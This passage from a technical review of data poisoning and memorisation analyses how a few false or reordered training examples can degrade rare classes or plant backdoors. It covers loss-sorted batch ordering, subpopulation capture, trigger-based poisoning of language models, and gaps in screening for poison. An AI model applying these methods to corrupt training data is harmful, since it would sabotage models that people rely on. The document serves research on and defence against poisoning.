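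A wrong label also does more harm in a small sample. With all 100 members of the group in the training set, one wrong label would probably have little effect. But more than a third of the 1% samples contain exactly one member, and if its label is wrong, the model has no correct example of the group. Engineers often draw a fixed number of examples from each class, which ensures that no class is missing, but groups within a class can still be.

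### Pruning a dataset

Engineers also shrink datasets to save computation. In data pruning, they score each training example by how useful or difficult it is and keep only the highest-scoring examples. Two research teams have checked how this affects individual classes, and their results appear at first to disagree.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) used three scoring methods to select 80% of ImageNet's images. They trained a network on each selection and compared its accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes with that of a network trained on the full dataset. With all three methods, the class accuracies (which this report calls recalls) stayed close to those of the full-dataset network. Accuracy fell slightly more on the classes that the full-dataset network classified worst.

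One of the scores was Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimate. In a separate comparison of overall accuracy, Sorscher and colleagues kept the 80% of images with the highest memorisation estimates. The correct class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the full dataset and 89.9% for a random 80%. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that removing the most memorised images reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

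Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found much more damage. They tested five existing pruning methods on several datasets and looked at the class with the lowest recall. The worst method was Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the images on which the network's confidence in the correct label varies most during training. When they used it to keep 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely. Yet for some combinations of network and dataset, including one on ImageNet, it arguably gave the best average accuracy. It removed the most images from the classes that were already hardest, so it seems to have raised accuracy on the easy classes by lowering it on the hard ones.

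A class that is missing from training has zero recall and undefined precision, and its members lower the precision of other classes, as in the hidden-class attack. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If a model assigns 100 images to a class, 70 of them correctly, the precision for that class is 70%. If the model also assigns it all 100 images from a missing class, its precision falls to 35%. If the model instead spreads those images evenly over ten such classes, the precision of each falls to 64%.

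Much of the disagreement between the two teams probably comes from how much data they removed. Sorscher and colleagues measured class accuracies with 80% of the data left. Vysogorets and colleagues kept as little as 10%, but they also found that existing methods had their highest accuracy on the worst class when 80% to 90% of the data remained. In that range, several methods did slightly better than training on the full dataset.

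Sorscher and colleagues also protected the small classes in their ImageNet experiments, by keeping at least half as many images of each class as they would have kept by pruning all classes equally. They had noticed that every scoring method they tested, except random selection, removed far more images from some classes than from others, because in some classes nearly all the images have low scores. With 80% of the data left, every class keeps at least 40% of its images, or around 500 for a typical ImageNet class. No class could disappear, whereas some did in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Overall accuracy was lower without this minimum. The two teams also used different scoring methods, and it's hard to say how much each difference contributed.

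### Choosing how many examples each class keeps

Vysogorets and colleagues propose setting a quota for each class and then choosing images at random within the class. They first train a model on the full dataset and measure each class's recall. They then keep a share of each class proportional to its error rate (one minus its recall). For example, if two classes of equal size had recalls of 90% and 60%, they would keep 20% of the first and 80% of the second to retain half of the data overall.

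With this method, Vysogorets and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-100 and raised the recall of the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than six points. The gain is striking, but the figures for the worst class are somewhat noisy because they averaged only three training runs and set aside half of the test images to calculate the quotas, which left about 50 per class for the final measurement.

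The same researchers give a simple example in which precision can also be calculated. It has two classes, each distributed along a line in a bell curve. The easy class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model picks a threshold and assigns everything above it to the hard class. If the classes are equally common in training, the best threshold misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. Removing a random half of the easy class's training examples shifts the threshold, and both error rates become 9.1%. The table shows the resulting recall and precision on test data with equal numbers of each class.

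| | Recall, equal classes in training | Recall, easy class halved | Precision, equal classes in training | Precision, easy class halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy class | 95.2% | 90.9% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| Hard class | 87.9% | 90.9% | 94.8% | 90.9% |

The hard class gains three points of recall and loses almost four points of precision, although its own training examples are the same. Only the proportion of the two classes has changed, as in Williams's analysis of adding correctly labelled examples. The hard classes of CIFAR-100 may well have lost precision in the same way as they gained recall, but Vysogorets and colleagues evaluate classes by recall, so their results would not show this.

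The example also explains why carefully choosing which examples to prune within a class may not help. Removing the most typical members of both classes, those close to the centres, takes more from the easy class, as it should. But the threshold hardly moves, because it depends on the examples near the boundary, which all remain. Random removal thins out those examples too, which is why Vysogorets and colleagues combine their quotas with random selection.

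### Training without memorisation

Researchers can also keep the images that a model would memorise and try to stop it from memorising them. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give every training image a random label in addition to its real one. A small extra layer predicts the random label from the features that the network computes. Because the random labels have nothing to do with the content of the images, this can work only if the features identify individual images. In a network trained normally on ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although there were 100,000 possible labels.

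To suppress memorisation, Becker and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss whenever the extra layer succeeds. The network must then learn features that don't identify the individual image. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when the researchers gave the images new random labels in every epoch, which left nothing to memorise. This supports their view that the improvement comes from less memorisation rather than a side effect of the penalty.

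The same penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for two different types of network. Becker and colleagues suspect that this is because CIFAR-100 has too few examples. With plenty of images, the network can replace what it has memorised with features that the whole class shares, but when there are too few, the features they share may be accidental. Consistent with this, the penalty stopped helping on ImageNet once the researchers removed a large part of the training set.

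They also tested it on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many training images and others very few. Without memorisation, the network could no longer correctly predict the classes with few images. Feldman and Zhang had expected something like this, because a rare subpopulation has few other examples from which the model could learn the same thing. Their long-tail theory develops this point.

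However, the penalty discourages any feature that helps to identify an image, including features that might also help the network recognise a rare class, so the loss of memorisation may not be the only cause of the failure on small classes. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer of features, it was only partly effective, because the random labels became easier to predict from some of the earlier layers. Applying it to all layers reduced memorisation in every layer but eliminated the gain on ImageNet.

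The effect on precision again depends on which classes the model assigns examples from the small classes to. It would be large mainly if most of those examples went to another rare class that the model still predicts. The measured damage would also be larger on a test set with equal numbers of every class, because small classes make up a much larger share of it than they would in practice.

### Changing only the order

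An attacker can do damage even with the complete, correctly labelled dataset by changing only the order in which the model sees it. The attack with genuine images described earlier replaced batches to plant a backdoor. In other experiments, Shumailov and colleagues kept the contents of every batch and changed only the order of the batches. During the first epoch, their attacker leaves the data unchanged and trains a second, simpler model on it. After that, the attacker sorts the batches by that model's loss, for example from lowest to highest.

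On CIFAR-10, four different sequences reduced test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. The networks still classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so training accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop. A model that sorts news articles by topic was almost unaffected, with changes of less than one point.

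The damage was far greater when the attacker sorted the individual images before forming the batches. Some batches then contain only low-loss images and others only high-loss images, so hardly any batch resembles the dataset as a whole. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did little better than random guessing. Three of the four sorting patterns lowered the news classifier's performance by 25 to 34 points, and the fourth lowered it by less than two.

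These experiments measure overall accuracy, which equals average precision, so they imply that precision fell on ordinary inputs. Sorting whole batches lowered average precision by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by 22 to 24 points on CIFAR-100, without adding false examples or leaving any out. The results don't show whether a few classes suffered most of the loss or all of them suffered equally. They also depend on an attacker who keeps sorting the data throughout training, because random shuffling would almost never produce such a sequence.

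## Theory of why networks depend on single rare examples

Deep networks often fit 95% to 100% of their training examples, including mislabelled and atypical ones, even when they classify only 50% to 80% of test inputs correctly. Classical learning theory treats this as a fault, because a model has to become more complex to fit a label that contradicts the general pattern. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner often has to fit such examples to reach the lowest possible error. The experiments on memorised ImageNet images in the previous section partly tested his theory, which also helps explain why a false example can have a large effect where there are few true ones.

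### A long tail of small groups

The theory starts from the claim that each class is a mixture of subpopulations of very different sizes. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these combinations are common and many are rare. The subpopulations need not match any category a person would name, because they depend on the features the learner computes.

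Some rare subpopulations appear exactly once in a training set, and others not at all. Feldman calls a training example a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation. He assumes that a learner can't reliably predict a subpopulation's label without training on an example from it, and that a single example noticeably improves those predictions.

The value of a singleton depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all inputs, learning its label can lower the error by about 1/n. If it is far rarer than that, the singleton is an outlier, and learning its label barely lowers the error. But both kinds of singleton appear once in the training data, and the true frequencies are unknown, so the learner can't distinguish them. Ignoring every singleton would lose the useful ones, so the best strategy is to fit them all.

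In one of Feldman's examples, half of all inputs come from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half from subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n². With 50,000 training examples, about 34,000 would be singletons, of which about 25,000 would be outliers. A learner has to fit all 34,000 singletons to benefit from the 9,000 that aren't outliers. Fitting the outliers does no harm, since hardly any future input will resemble them.

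The same argument applies to labelling errors. If a singleton's label is more likely to be correct than any other label, the learner does best to fit it, even though some singletons will be mislabelled. When a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many correctly labelled examples, the learner can detect the error from those examples, so fitting the wrong label is unnecessary and may do harm.

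### The cost of ignoring a singleton

In the simplest version of the theory, each of N possible inputs stands for a whole subpopulation. For any learning algorithm A, Feldman proves that

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong]

Here err(A) is the algorithm's expected error on new inputs, averaged over the possible learning problems, and opt is the lowest expected error that any algorithm can reach. E stands for the average over possible problems and training sets. The cost of each singleton is

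τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that this subpopulation appears exactly once in n examples is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. A learner that gets a singleton wrong can expect to get that share of future inputs wrong too.

Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by ignoring singletons when subpopulation frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If a learner ignored them all and guessed among ten equally likely classes, its error would be about seven percentage points above the minimum of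 15%.

The result depends on the shape of the tail. If every subpopulation is either common or extremely rare, and none has a frequency near 1/n, then τ₁ is close to zero and a learner loses almost no accuracy by ignoring singletons.

Wrong labels reduce the accuracy a network loses by ignoring a singleton, but they don't eliminate the loss. The loss is multiplied by the gap between the probability that the given label is right and the probability of the next most likely label. If someone replaces a fifth of all labels with random ones from ten equally likely classes, a singleton's label has an 82% chance of being right, and every other label has a 2% chance. The gap is 80 points, so ignoring a singleton still loses 80% as much accuracy as it would with perfect labels.

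Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so the theory depends on a link between a training example and similar new inputs. Feldman calls this link coupling, meaning that the model's prediction on a training example must resemble its predictions on other members of the same subpopulation. The weaker the coupling, the less error the model adds on new inputs by failing to fit a rare example. He proves that coupling is strong for some linear classifiers when the data has many dimensions and the subpopulations are different enough. He argues only that it is likely for deep networks, because their last layer behaves somewhat like both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example.

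### A lone false example

Feldman notes that one way to make predictions robust to poisoning is to ensure that changing any single training example hardly affects them. But such a learner can't memorise singletons, so it has the higher error on long-tailed data described above. A learner that reaches the lowest error must let single examples determine its predictions wherever data is sparse, so a false example placed there will determine them too. Relying on singletons reduces error when errors in the training data are random and fairly uncommon, but an attacker can choose the subpopulations where it fails.

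A simplified model, the local vote, shows how few false examples might be enough. Suppose a learner, like the idealised one described earlier, gives each subpopulation the most common label among that subpopulation's training examples, regardless of the rest of the training set. If a subpopulation has five correctly labelled examples in a training set of a million, six more with the same false label are enough to make the learner give it that label, although they make up only 0.0006% of the data.

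The table extends the calculation to groups of other sizes and adds the effect on precision. It assumes that new inputs have the same mix of groups as the clean training set, and that the attacker moves the whole group into a class to which the network normally assigns 1,000 of every million inputs, 900 of them correctly.

| Correctly labelled members | False examples needed | Share of the training set | Precision of the receiving class |
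|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0006% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 51 | 0.005% | 85.7% |
| 500 | 501 | 0.05% | 60.0% |

The groups that take the fewest false examples to capture barely affect precision, because so few inputs belong to them. In this model, each false example adds at most about one wrong assignment per million inputs. Halving the precision of the receiving class therefore takes about 1,000 false examples. That is only 0.1% of the training set, but it is about as many examples as the class has of its own (if its recall is also 90%). A group missing from the training set is an exception, since one false example is enough to capture it, but a group that makes up more than three in a million inputs has less than a 5% chance of being missing from a million random examples.

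Real networks differ from the local vote in several ways. False examples can affect them before reaching a majority, and in the subpopulation attacks described earlier, accuracy fell gradually. Networks also share features between groups, so correct examples of a similar group can protect a small one, and false examples can cause errors outside their own group. The groups depend on the network and can change during training, which makes them hard for an attacker to predict. The figure of six therefore illustrates the principle but doesn't predict the number for any particular network. The closest experimental match is the earlier attack with three false image-caption pairs, but its training set contained no correctly captioned copies of the image to outvote.

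### Evidence for and against the premises

Many memorised examples may be useless. *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), points out that models are likely to memorise all the examples in the tail, but that some of these do not significantly influence any test input. During training, useless or mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful ones. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts that a learner will fit many outliers for the sake of a few useful examples.

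The ImageNet measurements fit this description, since only a small share of the memorised training images had a strong measured influence on any test image. The others could still be useful. ImageNet has only one test image for every 26 training images, so a subpopulation that appears once in training will usually be missing from the test set, and its influence can't be measured there.

Memorisation scores can also be low for examples that matter as a group. Usynin and colleagues report evidence that the estimated scores tend to fall for examples that occur many times. The local vote explains why. If eight false examples outnumber five correct ones, removing any one of the eight doesn't change the prediction, so each has a memorisation score of zero, although together they determine the prediction. Someone who screens a dataset for poison by looking for highly memorised examples could therefore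 miss a small cluster of near-copies.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* is more cautious about the theory's reach.

This 2025 survey cites experiments on images and text as support for the theory, but warns that memorising errors may lower performance when many labels are wrong. It also says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. The evidence from text includes *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which measures memorisation with influence functions. Usynin and colleagues trust these less than retraining, because in deep networks their estimates correlate poorly with the actual effect of leaving an example out. The ImageNet experiments used retraining, so they are stronger evidence.

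When researchers suppressed memorisation on ImageNet-LT, the network failed on small classes, which also fits the theory. None of this evidence concerns precision directly, and the theorem is only about overall error.

### Rare features in new combinations

In the long-tail theory, memorising an example helps a model with other inputs from the same subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can also help with inputs outside that subpopulation if the model learns a rare feature from the example and combines it with other features.

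The analysis begins with a linear model, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the prediction. Most training examples contain common features and at most one rare one. The common features appear often enough for the model to learn their contributions accurately. The rest of an example's label must then come from its rare feature, so a single example can be enough to learn that feature. The model can also predict correctly when two rare features appear together, even if no training example contained both.

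Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on a simple task, adding up the digits in three MNIST images. They took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and put each into the training data exactly once. Each test input contained two of these characters, which had never appeared together in training. The table shows the test loss with and without strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that prevented the networks from memorising the training data.

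| How the network combines the three images | Test loss with memorisation | Test loss without |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up three separate predictions | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three images together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorisation helped only the networks that processed each image separately. The test reused the same ten character images, so it measured whether a network could recombine what it had memorised, not whether it could recognise a new drawing of the same character. Strong weight decay may also have harmed the networks in ways unrelated to memorisation.

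Composition could also spread errors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled rare features can make memorisation harmful. In the linear model, if the only example of a rare feature has a label that is too high by 3, the model will attribute the extra 3 to that feature and add it to every prediction where the feature appears. The false example then affects inputs well beyond those that resemble it as a whole. As with a backdoor's trigger, the effect on precision would depend more on how many inputs contain the feature than on the size of the original subpopulation.

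### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but the same limit applies to poison. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets Z and Z′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outcomes,

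P(M(Z) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(Z′) is in S) + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in training. A smaller ε gives a stricter limit, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions, which we set to zero in the following calculations. If an attacker changes k examples, we can apply the inequality once for each change, so the probability of any outcome can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, that factor is e¹, or about 2.7. If training on clean data gives a 1% chance of misclassifying an input, ten poisoned examples can raise it to at most 2.7%. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. Its last two rows use the fact that the chance of a correct answer can't shrink by more than the same factor.

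| ε | Poisoned examples | Factor e^(kε) | Highest possible chance of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses the same kind of argument to show that an attacker who can change only k examples can't get arbitrarily close to their goal.

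Even a factor of 2.7 allows a large fall in a rare class's precision. In the earlier example, a class receives 900 correct and 99 wrong assignments per 100,000 inputs. Ten poisoned examples could raise the expected number of wrong assignments to 269, which would lower precision from 90% to 77% if recall stayed the same. This is the worst case under the guarantee, and an actual attack might achieve far less.

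### The cost for rare data

The limit also applies to the true examples that a model needs. Feldman shows that if a singleton's label is one of ten equally likely classes, a private learner can fit it with a probability of at most e^ε/10, ignoring δ. This bound is 11% at ε = 0.1, barely above the 10% from guessing, and about 60% at ε = 1.8.

He also calculates how much the looser limit raises overall error, for ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. With 50,000 training examples, the lowest possible error is 1.8%, and privacy adds at least 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the minimum is 11.3%, and privacy adds at least 3.5 points. If these were two groups in one dataset, the same privacy protection would raise the smaller group's error by more than twice as much.

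Engineers usually train private networks with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to each update. The shortening reduces the influence of both rare and mislabelled examples because they tend to have large gradients.

Zhang and colleagues analyse this method in a two-layer network trained on artificial data. Each input contains a signal shared by its whole class, along with noise whose pattern depends on the class. The network can classify an input by the signal or by memorised noise patterns. DP-SGD weakens this memorisation, and their upper bound on test error grows faster with privacy noise for inputs whose classification relies on those patterns than for the data as a whole. Their bound on training loss also contains a term that doubles when a class's share of the training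 set halves, all else being equal. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that the actual errors differ in the same way, so the experiments are needed as evidence.

The researchers trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both without differential privacy and with it (ε = 8, δ = 0.00001). They ranked test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class, and treated the highest-ranked images as the long tail. Accuracy was nearly the same for high-ranked and low-ranked images without privacy, but significantly lower for the high-ranked ones with it. This agrees with the theory, although the ranking measures how unusual an image is within its class, which isn't quite the same as whether it belongs to a rare subpopulation.

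At ε = 8, the formal guarantee allows a single poisoned example to make a training outcome almost 3,000 times more likely, so it offers practically no protection against poisoning. Shortening gradients and adding noise may still weaken real attacks, which needn't reach this worst case. But accuracy on unusual images had already fallen at ε = 8, and a guarantee strong enough to limit the effect of ten poisoned examples would require an ε about 80 times smaller.

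## Theory of how far a small share of poison can move a model

The long-tail theory explains how a few false examples can control a model's predictions for a rare group. They have less effect on common inputs, where thousands of correct examples counteract them. In a smooth training problem, a small share of poison therefore does very little damage on average, but it can still change one class much more.

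### Average loss rises with the square of the poison rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, consider a model that minimises its average loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned data:

L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ)

Here ε is the poison rate (it no longer stands for the privacy limit of the previous section), θ stands for the parameters, and L_P and L_Q are the average losses on clean and poisoned data. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the clean loss and θ_ε those that minimise the mixture. For small ε, they prove that

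θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

The vector g is the gradient of the poison loss minus the gradient of the clean loss, both at θ₀. The clean gradient is zero there, so g equals the gradient of the poison loss. H is the Hessian of the clean loss, the same matrix of curvatures as in the influence formula, and multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. As with influence, the parameters move furthest in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat.

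The formula comes from balancing two gradients. Moving the parameters a small amount d away from θ₀ makes the gradient of the clean loss about Hd, and the poison adds εg. The two cancel at the new optimum. For a single poisoned example among N, ε is about 1/N, and the formula gives the same shift that Koh and Liang used to estimate influence.

The loss on clean test data then rises by

ΔR ≈ (ε²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

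where R is the average clean test loss, G is its Hessian at θ₀, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. The rise depends on ε² because θ₀ lies at the bottom of a bowl. The slope there is zero, so a small step in any direction costs almost nothing. Halving the poison rate cuts the damage to a quarter.

The proof requires losses smooth enough to equal their power series, a clean loss that curves upwards in every direction at θ₀, and a test loss that is also lowest at θ₀. Large networks often break the second condition because they have more parameters than training examples and many directions in which the clean loss is flat.

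### One class can change in direct proportion

The average loss is a weighted sum of the losses on the separate classes. At θ₀ the slopes of the class losses cancel in that sum, but each one can still be far from zero. Training settles where any further gain for one class would cost the others just as much. A small shift therefore changes the loss of class k by about

ΔR_k ≈ −ε · (∇R_k)ᵀH⁻¹g

where ∇R_k is the gradient of that class's loss at θ₀. This change is proportional to ε rather than ε². The gains and losses of the classes cancel in the average, apart from the small ε² term.

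Suppose a model has one parameter and two equally weighted classes. At the clean optimum, class A's loss has a slope of −1 and class B's has a slope of +1. Both losses have a curvature of 0.01, and the poison's push g is 1. A poison rate of 0.1% moves the parameter by −0.001/0.01, or −0.1.

| Poison rate | Shift of the parameter | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss | Change in average loss |
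|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.0000005 |
| 0.1% | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.00005 |
| 1% | −1 | +1.005 | −0.995 | +0.005 |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the loss on class A changes 2,000 times as much as the average loss. Someone who monitors only the average would miss the change.

The effect is this large because the curvature is low. With a curvature of 1, the same poison would raise A's loss by only 0.001. A rare class can easily produce low curvature. If only the examples of one class constrain a parameter, and that class makes up a share π of the data, the curvature of the average loss is πh, where h is the curvature of the class's own loss. The shift becomes −(ε/π) · g/h, so the poison's effect depends on its size relative to that of the class, as in the subpopulation attacks.

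A change in loss doesn't necessarily change precision, because only inputs near the decision boundary get a new label. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard class on a line, suppose poison moves the best threshold by 0.05 towards the easy class. Overall accuracy falls by only about 0.06 percentage points, but the hard class's precision falls from 94.8% to 93.7%, while its recall rises by about one point.

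A network that fits all its training data has almost no loss on any training example, so the training loss for each class has almost no slope. The first-order effect then applies to the loss on new inputs, where the slopes for the classes need not be zero. Even the average test loss can have a slope, because training doesn't minimize the test loss. The average can then also change in proportion to ε, as Halder and colleagues note in discussing language models.

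### Heavy-tailed data breaks the square law

Halder and colleagues developed their theory because their experiments didn't follow the square law. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned chat exchanges. In each exchange, a trigger preceded random characters or, in a second set of runs, French text. For every poison rate, they compared the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model.

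The relative increase roughly followed Cε^a, where C and a were fitted to the results. The exponent a wasn't a whole number. It reportedly started near 1 in both small and large models, then fell during training in the small ones and rose in the large ones.

Part of this effect may have a simpler cause. The poisoned and clean models trained on the same total number of tokens, so at a poison rate of 1% the poisoned model got 1% less clean text. That would raise perplexity roughly in proportion to ε even if the poison were harmless. The poison rates were also higher than in most backdoor experiments. Perplexity is an average over all clean text, so the runs don't show whether it rose more on some kinds of text than on others.

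They attribute this to the data's heavy tail, which means that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In the model they solve, the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means a heavier tail. The learner can limit the poison by cutting every value down to a ceiling τ. Lowering the ceiling reduces the poison's influence but discards more of the useful information in the tail. The best ceiling depends on the poison rate, and this dependence breaks the smoothness required for the ε² proof.

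Each example in this model carries information about only one of many parameters. With ample data, every parameter has many clean examples and some poisoned ones. The ceiling τ then causes an error of order τ^(−(q−1)), the poison causes an error of order ετ, and the loss grows with the square of their sum. The best τ is of order ε^(−1/q), which gives a loss of order ε^(2−2/q).

The result is worse when there are about as many parameters as examples. Each parameter then has only a few clean examples, and most have no poisoned ones. Lowering the poison rate ε reduces the number of parameters the poison reaches, but not the damage to each one. The damage is of order τ² per affected parameter and ετ² in total. The ceiling τ adds τ^(−q) to the loss, and the value of τ that best balances the two terms gives a loss of order ε^(q/(q+2)).

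| Setting | Exponent of ε | Fall in damage when the poison rate falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth problem | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Ample data, q = 4 | 1.5 | 1,000-fold |
| Ample data, q = 2 | 1 | 100-fold |
| Few examples per parameter, q = 4 | 0.67 | About 22-fold |
| Few examples per parameter, q = 2 | 0.5 | 10-fold |

Simulations of the model matched both exponents for values of q between 1.5 and 4. The setting with few examples per parameter resembles the singletons in Feldman's theory, since hardly any clean examples counteract a false one. In this setting, the exponent approaches 1 rather than 2 as the tail gets thinner (as q grows).

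The link to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the ceiling, because training adjusts the parameters quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly in flat ones. Longer training captures more of the rare information but also gives the poison more time to move the parameters in flat directions.

This produces a fractional exponent only if nearly flat directions are common enough to form a heavy tail of their own. They found evidence of such a tail in one model with 168 million parameters, although part of the measurement was numerically unreliable. They also assume that their training runs lasted about as long as it takes for the two effects to balance.

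### How much poison the best defence could tolerate

These results all concern particular ways of training. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) ask how much poison any method could withstand. Suppose the best possible learner needs at least n randomly drawn clean examples to predict a given input's label with some fixed reliability. Wang et al. conjecture that in a training set of N examples, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can add and remove on the order of N/n examples and so reduce any learner's chance of predicting that label correctly to that of a random guess.

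Intuitively, if N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average. The learner may therefore not get the n clean examples it needs.

Suppose the training set has a million examples. If 100 random examples are enough to predict a common kind of input, N/n is 10,000, or 1% of the data. For an input from a group that makes up one in 100,000 examples, a learner that can recognise the group only from its own members needs about 100,000 random examples to expect one member, so N/n is about 10, or 0.001% of the data. The training set contains about ten genuine members of this group, so ten false ones would match them in number, as in the local vote.

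Wang and colleagues analyse three simple cases. In the first, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat it by changing about N/k of the N training examples. In the second, the learner has to memorise m unrelated inputs one by one, and the same result holds with m in place of k.

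The third case has k classes shaped like round clouds of points. The learner needs n examples, where n is at least on the order of k/Δ. Δ ranges from 0 to 1 and is small when the input is almost as close to another class's centre as to its own. The attacker can succeed by changing about ΔN/k examples. This matches the conjecture only if some learner can succeed with on the order of k/Δ examples, because the proof gives only a minimum for n.

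In a more general argument, the input has different correct labels in two possible worlds, but the worlds produce different training examples only a share δ of the time. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the two worlds apart, and an attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing about δN of the N training examples.

But with very noisy labels, a learner may need far more than 1/δ examples, and then the conjecture seems to fail as stated. Suppose there are two classes, every training example has the same input, and only 51% of the labels are correct. A majority vote needs about 1,100 examples to be right three times out of four, so with a million examples, N/n is about 900. But the correct label leads by about 20,000 votes, so an attacker has to add about 20,000 false labels to make either label equally likely to win. That is about twenty times N/n.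 With 50.1% correct labels, the attacker needs more than two hundred times N/n, so no fixed constant can account for the difference. The conjecture is more plausible where labels are reliable, as in the first two cases.

### A defence that comes close to the limit

Deep Partition Aggregation can reach the conjectured limit up to a constant factor. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. An added or removed example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

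For the two inputs above, the method tolerates the following amounts of poison if 80% of the models vote for the correct class and 20% vote for one wrong class.

| | Common input | Rare input |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per part (n) | 100 | 100,000 |
| Number of parts (N/n) | 10,000 | 10 |
| Additions or removals that can't change the result | About 3,000 | About 3 |

But an engineer has to choose one number of parts for all inputs. With 10,000 parts, only about ten models would train on any examples from the rare group, and the other 9,990 would outvote them even without poison. Differential privacy involves the same trade-off.

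A model can tolerate more poison if it needs fewer clean examples to learn the task, that is, if n is smaller. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding more random variation to the training images, such as changes in colour or shape, so that each model learned more from the same number of images. At about the same accuracy, the number of changes to the training set that the models were guaranteed to tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of German traffic signs.

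### Learners that pick the rule with the fewest errors

A different bound applies to a learner that picks, from a fixed set of rules, the one with the fewest training errors. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives an example with random strings of zeros and ones, in which the correct label depends only on the number of ones. The learner gives all strings with the same number of ones their most common training label, as in the local vote. An attacker can therefore change the label the learner gives such a group by flipping the labels of just over half its training examples.

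An attacker who flips slightly more than 1% of the labels can force an error of at least 2% by choosing groups that together make up 2% of the inputs. This works if the strings are long enough that no single group is too large, and if the training set is large enough to contain examples from every chosen group. The error grows in proportion to the share of poison, not with its square, because a majority vote changes the label of a whole group.

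Twice the poison rate is also about the highest error rate an attacker can cause by flipping labels in such a setting. The true rule disagrees only with the flipped labels, so the rule with the fewest errors on the training labels disagrees with at most that many. It can therefore be wrong on at most twice as many training examples as the attacker flipped. With enough data for the set of rules being considered, nearly the same limit holds on new inputs.

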